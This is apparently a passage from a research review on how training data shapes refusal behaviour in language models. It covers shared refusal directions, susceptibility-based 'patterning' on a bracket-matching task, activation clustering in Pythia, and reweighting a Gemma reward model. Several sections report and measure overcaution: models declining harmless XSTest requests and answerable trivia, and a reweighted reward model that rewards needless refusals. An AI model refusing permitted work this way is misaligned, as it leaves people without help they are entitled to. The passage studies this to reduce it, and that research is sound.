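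Models may learn to recognize impossible questions during pretraining. Du and Hu could distinguish impossible from answerable mathematics questions almost perfectly from the activity of six base models, and the direction they used was already largely separate from the one for harm. Yet chat models often answered impossible questions as though the questions had solutions. Such models may need training examples that teach them how to respond appropriately to questions they already recognize as impossible, rather than how to recognize them.

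Son and colleagues seem to have found the opposite order, with the common part in the earlier layers and the separation in the last ones. But they measured activity at the last token of the prompt, when the model had processed the rest of the request. Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness direction at the request itself and the refusal direction after it, so separate recognition could happen at earlier tokens. The late separation would then reflect the model preparing its stated reason. This fits training answers like those Kim and Kim studied, which begin with a standard apology and continue with a specific rationale.

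The similarity was slightly higher in the original chat models than in the versions that Son and colleagues trained further with added refusal data. That data therefore did not create the common direction, which could have come from the developers' fine-tuning or from pretraining.

Versions trained on only one kind of refusal provide better evidence that data for one kind can affect the other. The table shows percentages. TriviaQA contains ordinary trivia questions.

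| Model and added data | TriviaQA refused | TriviaQA correct | Harmless XSTest refused | Harmful AdvBench refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 17 | 63 | 26 | 21 |
| Llama, knowledge refusals | 40 | 52 | 60 | 31 |
| Llama, safety refusals | 32 | 49 | 12 | 65 |
| Qwen, none | 25 | 45 | 35 | 12 |
| Qwen, knowledge refusals | 45 | 44 | 55 | 24 |
| Qwen, safety refusals | 40 | 39 | 20 | 55 |
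| Gemma, none | 12 | 68 | 83 | 57 |
| Gemma, knowledge refusals | 37 | 53 | 69 | 70 |
| Gemma, safety refusals | 42 | 45 | 80 | 70 |

Safety data increased refusals of trivia questions by 15 to 30 points. In Llama, correct answers fell by almost as much as refusals rose, while wrong answers hardly changed, so the model did not simply get better at declining questions it would have answered wrongly. Knowledge data made all three models refuse harmful requests more often. Llama and Qwen also refused harmless requests more often, while Gemma refused them less often.

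The order of training also mattered, an effect that a developer would miss by examining only the content of the two datasets. Llama refused 15 percent of the harmless XSTest requests when it was trained on the knowledge data before the safety data, and 75 percent when the order was reversed.

These results fit a common mechanism but don't establish one. The experiments didn't test the effect of an equal amount of fine-tuning without refusals, and training on the knowledge data also cut Llama's score on school mathematics from 66 to 42 percent, so some of the changes may reflect general damage to the model. The starting figures are also puzzling. The original Llama refused every unsafe XSTest request but only 21 percent of AdvBench requests, whereas Kim and Kim found that Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant complied with just 7 percent of AdvBench requests.

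### Connecting the mechanism to the data

Refusals that share one mechanism can still be made for the right reasons. A model could judge harm from the user's purpose, recognize when it doesn't know an answer, and use the same mechanism to decline in both cases. Two separate mechanisms could also both be shortcuts, if one reacted to alarming words and the other to unfamiliar names. To detect such shortcuts, researchers have to test requests where these cues would lead to the wrong response, such as an answerable question about a real person with an unusual name.

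A retraining experiment could test whether similar wording creates the common mechanism. Researchers would train two copies of a base model on the same harmful requests and unanswerable questions. For one copy, every refusal in the training data would open with the same apology. For the other, refusals of harmful requests would open differently from refusals of unanswerable questions. The researchers would then train both copies on more safety examples, but no more unanswerable questions, and measure how often each declined trivia questions it had previously answered correctly. They would need several runs of each, and a control trained on the same number of ordinary examples in place of the added safety examples.

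If the shared wording causes the connection, the copy with separate openings should have less similar refusal directions, and the extra safety data should affect its answers to trivia less. If the two copies behave alike, the connection more likely comes from pretraining or from similarities between the requests. Repeating the experiment with different requests but the same answers would help distinguish these two explanations.

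## Grouping training data by mechanism in small models

Researchers who group a chat model's refusals by mechanism have no known correct grouping to check theirs against, because nobody knows in advance which mechanism the model uses to refuse. A small artificial task can provide one. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used a task that a model can solve perfectly in two ways. They measured how individual training examples affect each solution, then changed the data to make one solution more common.

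### Two rules for matching brackets

The task is to decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. A person can check this by keeping a running total, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The string is correct if the total ends at zero and never falls below zero. A model could also check only the first condition, which is that the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Wang and Murfet call the full check Nested and the simpler one Equal-Count.

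| String | Running total | Nested | Equal-Count | Kind of string used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | Yes |
| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | reject | reject | Yes |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | reject | accept | No |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | reject | accept | No |

The training data consist of 100,000 correct strings and 100,000 incorrect ones, with none like the last two in the table, so both rules fit the data perfectly. The "Outline" data would have the same flaw if all 100 harmful requests opened with that word. Equal-Count works like a shortcut here, although having equal numbers of opening and closing brackets is part of what makes a string correct.

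Testing a model on the strings missing from training shows which rule it has learned, because a Nested model rejects them and an Equal-Count model accepts them. In earlier work on this task, most models ended up close to one of the two rules, and which one depended on their architecture, training settings and random starting weights.

### Why equal losses don't mean equal odds

Bayesian learning gives every setting of the weights a probability, which is higher when the loss is lower. The total probability of a solution therefore depends on how many nearby settings work almost as well. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings around a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. Then

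$$\lambda=-\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

If a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² + v², the settings with a loss below ε fill a disk of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so the coefficient λ is 1. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of (u + v)², where raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss. The settings with a loss below ε then fill a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. A lower λ means the solution leaves the weights more freedom to vary.

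With n training examples, the probable settings are roughly those whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum, and their volume shrinks in proportion to n to the power −λ. If solutions A and B have the same loss, the odds of A over B are therefore about

$$n^{\lambda_B-\lambda_A}$$

leaving out smaller terms. With 200,000 examples and a difference of ½ between the coefficients, the solution with the lower one is about 450 times as probable. This is the measure of complexity behind the argument of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues that a simple solution can beat one that fits slightly better.

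Researchers can't compute these volumes for a real network, so they estimate λ by sampling. They start from the trained weights and take gradient steps with added random noise, while a penalty pulls the weights back toward their starting point. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left[\operatorname{mean}L(w)-L(w^*)\right]$$

where w* stands for the trained weights, the mean is over the sampled settings w, and β controls how strongly the sampling favors a low loss. If small random changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, λ is high.

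### Susceptibilities

The loss depends on the training data, so changing the data also changes λ. A susceptibility measures how much one training example contributes to such a change. For an example z with loss ℓ_z, and any quantity φ that depends on the weights,

$$\chi_z(\phi)=-\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi,\;\ell_z-L\right]$$

where the covariance is over the sampled settings and L is the average loss on the data. Apart from a constant factor, this is the rate at which the average of φ changes as z receives more weight. Extra weight on z makes settings that do badly on z less probable. If φ tends to be high in those settings, its average falls.

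Suppose sampling produces four equally likely settings, with φ values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and corresponding ℓ_z − L values of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The covariance is −0.25, so the susceptibility is 0.25. If z gets enough extra weight to multiply each setting's probability by exp(−(ℓ_z − L)), before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the susceptibility predicts that the average of φ will rise from 2.5 to 2.75. The exact new average is 2.747.

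Susceptibilities are closely related to the influence functions that Luo and colleagues used to study abstention. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses essentially the same covariance under the name "Bayesian influence function", which can be computed from samples alone, without inverting a curvature matrix. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), who introduced susceptibilities as a way to study networks, show in *Structural Inference* that these influence functions are the special case where φ is the loss on a test example. They were more interested in choices of φ that describe part of a model, such as one attention head. Examples can then have similar scores because they affect the same part, even if they share no words.

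### From a desired change back to the data

Wang and Murfet put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with one row for each quantity φ and one column for each training example. A small change in the weights of the examples, dh, then changes the averages of the quantities by dμ:

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad\text{so}\qquad dh=\chi^{+}d\mu$$

The second equation reverses the first. A researcher chooses the structural change dμ, and the pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change to the data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning.

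In the bracket task, χ has two rows. One contains each string's susceptibility for the Nested solution, meaning its effect on that solution's coefficient, and the other contains the same for the Equal-Count solution. Lowering the Nested coefficient and raising the Equal-Count coefficient would make Nested more common. If the two rows are at right angles and equally long, the calculated change in the strings' weights is proportional to χ^EQ − χ^N. For example, suppose four strings have susceptibilities of 1, −1, 0 and 0 for Nested and 0, 0, 1 and −1 for Equal-Count. Changing their weights by −½, ½, ½ and −½ lowers the Nested coefficient by 1 and raises the Equal-Count coefficient by 1.

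Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 models. They compared the three models closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count, and two types of string stood out among those with the largest differences. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`, and giving them more weight should raise the coefficient of Nested. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind and a running total that is mostly below zero, as in `))()`, and giving them more weight should raise the coefficient of Equal-Count.

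Both rules reject all of these strings, so a developer looking for examples that distinguish the rules would have passed over them. But even when two rules give the same answer on an example, one may fit it more easily than the other. An almost nested string's total drops below zero only at the very end, so the unequal count is the more obvious clue. In an almost equal string, the count is off by only two, but the total is below zero for much of the string, which only Nested checks for. This explanation is a guess made in hindsight, but it matches the direction of both predictions.

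### How far retraining shifted the rules

Wang and Murfet wrote a program to generate more strings of each type and substituted these for randomly chosen incorrect strings in the training data, rather than retraining with the computed weights. The almost nested strings replaced 37 percent of the incorrect ones, and the almost equal strings replaced about two thirds. They then trained 100 models on each dataset. The table also shows how the new data changed the coefficients of 15 existing models.

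| Training data | Coefficient of Nested models | Coefficient of Equal-Count models | Mean share of the left-out strings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 31.0% |
| With almost nested strings | Rose substantially | Hardly changed | 0.4% |
| With almost equal strings | Fell substantially | Fell less | 49.7% |

If every model followed one rule exactly, the last column would be the percentage of models that learned Nested. On the original data, most models learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested. With the almost nested strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. With the almost equal strings, the share that learned Nested rose to about half.

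The first change to the data worked as predicted, both in its effect on the coefficients and in the rule that models learned. The second also moved the models in the intended direction, but it did so by making Nested simpler, when Wang and Murfet had meant to make Equal-Count more complex. They suggest that the prediction failed because the theory applies to very small changes in the data, and theirs were large. The almost nested strings may have had a stronger effect because they are rarer, making up about 0.5 percent of random strings compared with 3.7 percent for the almost equal ones.

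The experiment would be more convincing with a control that repeated the same number of ordinary incorrect strings, since repetition also makes the data less varied. Even so, repetition alone would not explain why the two datasets pushed models in opposite directions. The result also matters for auditing safety data, because examples that seem irrelevant to the choice between two rules, since both handle them correctly, can determine which rule a model learns.

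### From one circuit to 510 clusters

Wang and Murfet knew both rules in the bracket task before they measured anything, but susceptibilities can also help find mechanisms that researchers have not specified. Baker and colleagues computed them for the 16 attention heads of a language model with 3 million parameters, using a large sample of tokens in context. They looked for the main directions in which the tokens' responses varied. The second direction separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns, from all the other heads. In the data, it separated repeated patterns from word endings. The split between heads appeared in all four models they trained from different random starts, although this direction accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation.

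Wang and Murfet used the result to control the circuit. During training, they multiplied the loss on tokens that strongly engaged it by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Higher multipliers made them form sooner, and models trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The heads still formed when Chen, Luo and Pan ignored the most influential tenth of examples during part of training, perhaps because Wang and Murfet removed the relevant signal from every text throughout training. This also makes their result with a multiplier of 0 less surprising, since a model that is never trained to predict repetitions is unlikely to learn to continue them.

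In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They took 780,000 examples, 60,000 from each of 13 sources, including code, scientific papers and court opinions. Each example was a context and the token that came next. For each example, they computed one susceptibility per attention head.

They expected examples to have similar lists if the model predicts them for similar reasons. The theory treats the data as a mixture of patterns, such as "a closing tag follows an HTML element" or "a capital letter follows a full stop". With the patterns indexed by two letters, one for the context and one for the continuation, the list for token y in context x is

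$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi$$

where s is how strongly a pattern accounts for y following x, χ_αβ is the model's response to that pattern, and the last term is the same for every example. The values of s depend only on the data, and the responses depend on what the model has learned.

Suppose there are two patterns and two heads. The model's response to the first pattern is (3, 0) and its response to the second is (0, 2). Ignoring the constant term, an example with pattern strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 is at (2.7, 0.2), and one with strengths of 0.8 and 0.1 is at (2.4, 0.2). These two examples are close together even if they share no words. An example with strengths of 0.1 and 0.9 is far away, at (0.3, 1.8). If the model had never learned the second pattern, its response to it would be (0, 0), and examples that differed only in that pattern would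 be at the same point. The groups should therefore reflect distinctions the model has learned.

Gordon and colleagues linked each example to its 45 nearest neighbors and found 510 clusters with many links inside them and few leading out. Some clusters separate different uses of one token, such as an asterisk that means multiplication and one that marks italics. Others group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would", or the letters used as variables after a multiplication sign. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90 percent of their examples.

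The 510 clusters do not cover everything the model does, because the search discarded the dense middle of the data and kept distinct groups around its edges. The link between a cluster and a single pattern is a hypothesis, since nobody can compute the patterns for the full distribution of text. As an independent check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder features from a larger model, Pythia-70M, and found matches for 259 (50.8 percent). They warn against making too much of this figure. Several features are usually active on the same token, but an example can belong to only one cluster, so a cluster without a match may still be genuine.

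When Gordon and colleagues recomputed the links using larger models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the original clusters still had far fewer outside links than random groups. But when they searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models probably distinguish more patterns, so the lower number may mean that the sampling is worse or that the groups overlap more.

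This evidence connects data to mechanism less directly than the bracket experiment does, because Gordon and colleagues did not remove a cluster from the training data and retrain to see whether the corresponding response disappeared. The themes are mostly grammar, punctuation, code and mathematics, as expected in such a small model. It is unknown whether requests that a chat model refuses for similar reasons would cluster in the same way.

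### Does training resemble sampling, and is the sampling accurate?

Patterning predicts how a change in the data will alter Bayesian probabilities. This helps a developer only if ordinary training tends to find the solutions that Bayesian learning favors, which Wang and Murfet acknowledge is a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. Their results partly support it, since lowering a rule's relative complexity made models more likely to learn it. However, by the formula for the odds, Bayesian learning on 200,000 examples should almost always favor the same rule unless the two rules' coefficients are nearly equal, yet both rules appeared among models trained on the original data. Ordinary training may therefore share the Bayesian preference for simpler solutions without matching the Bayesian odds.

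The method also relies on accurate samples, and Baker and colleagues call the quality of the sampling their main limitation. Ji and colleagues tested the sampling in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on strings with several types of bracket. They first removed components of the model to find the 26 attention heads and other components that affected its predictions most. Standard SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the predictions, so the samples described a region well beyond the trained solution. When they made the penalty strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected the penalty and almost nothing about the data.

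Ji and colleagues then limited the samples to settings that preserved the predictions. Over the course of training, the curvature of the loss around a component's weights changed roughly in step with the component's importance to the predictions, with a median correlation of 0.51. Replacing each component's importance with the median for all components gave a correlation of 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. Some of their other measures did follow individual components. The experiment concerned learning coefficients, not susceptibilities, so it doesn't invalidate the clusters. But it shows that a plausible estimate in a large model may contain little information about the component it is meant to describe.

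The amount of computation required is another obstacle. In the 3-million-parameter model, computing the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster than the computation needed to measure one set of weights.

### Applying the method to refusals

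For refusal, a developer could start with the four kinds of request in the "Outline" test. Each quantity φ would be the model's loss on the desired answers to one kind of request, so every training example would have four susceptibilities. An example that teaches the word rule would lower the loss on harmful requests with the word but raise it on harmless requests with the word. An example that teaches intent would lower both. Grouping the examples by these four numbers would sort them by the rule they support, regardless of topic. The developer could then solve for training-data weights that lower the loss where word and intent conflict, retrain the model, and test it on new requests.

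Like the influence scores for abstention, the susceptibilities could favor training examples that merely share the wording of the desired refusals. Using several phrasings would reduce this problem. Adding quantities tied to individual attention heads would also reduce it, and would make the groups correspond more closely to the mechanism.

No published experiment of this kind examines a chat model's own refusals. The closest is *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which used patterning on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train chat models. This one, based on Google's Gemma 2, learned from 74,508 preference pairs and favored long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers measured this bias with RM-Bench, which has three sets of answer pairs. The better answer is longer and more formatted in the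 Easy set and plainer in the Hard set, while the two answers match in style in the Normal set.

They chose a target that raised the loss on the Easy set and lowered it on the other two, computed a weight for every preference pair, and retrained. Accuracy on the Hard set rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent, averaged over five training runs, and accuracy on the Easy set fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent. The model therefore relied less on style, but its overall accuracy hardly changed.

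The new weights had a serious side effect on harmless requests that look alarming, where the better answer helps and the worse one refuses. On the Easy version of these, where the helpful answer is the longer or more formatted one, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. The researchers suspected that the drop came from preference pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favor of an answer more than twice as long. These 2,112 pairs made up less than 3 percent of the data, and their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. The weight was negative for 27 percent of them, which the researchers implemented by swapping the two answers, so training rewarded the refusal.

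When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the gain on the Hard set remained. So a small, identifiable group of pairs did much to support the model's preference for helping over needless refusal. Unlike most of the behaviors that Rosser and Lee tried to filter out of Olmo 3, this one changed a great deal when the weights on a few percent of the data changed. But the researchers found the group by searching the answers for refusal phrases and comparing their lengths, not by clustering the pairs' susceptibilities. The result shows that the weights can help diagnose a side effect, but not whether grouping by mechanism would have found the same pairs. Xiao and Aranguri's clustering of OLMo 2's preference pairs came closer to grouping by mechanism, though it used differences in activity instead of susceptibilities.

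The researchers avoided most of the side effect with a finer target. They measured losses separately for five kinds of request, including harmless ones that look alarming, and aimed to reduce reliance on style in each. Accuracy on the Easy version of the alarming-looking requests fell by only 1.7 points. The gain on the Hard set was smaller, at 10.2 points, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. A developer who used patterning to strengthen refusals would also need to include harmless requests in the target, or the computed weights could lower accuracy on them.

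This experiment also went far beyond the small changes that the theory assumes. Many weights changed by more than half, and the researchers treat the usefulness of the computed direction at that strength as an experimental finding. The measurements took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. Reusing the weights raised accuracy on the Hard set by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and by 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter version, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different developer. Part of what the weights captured was therefore specific to the Gemma models, even though all the reward models learned from the same preference pairs.
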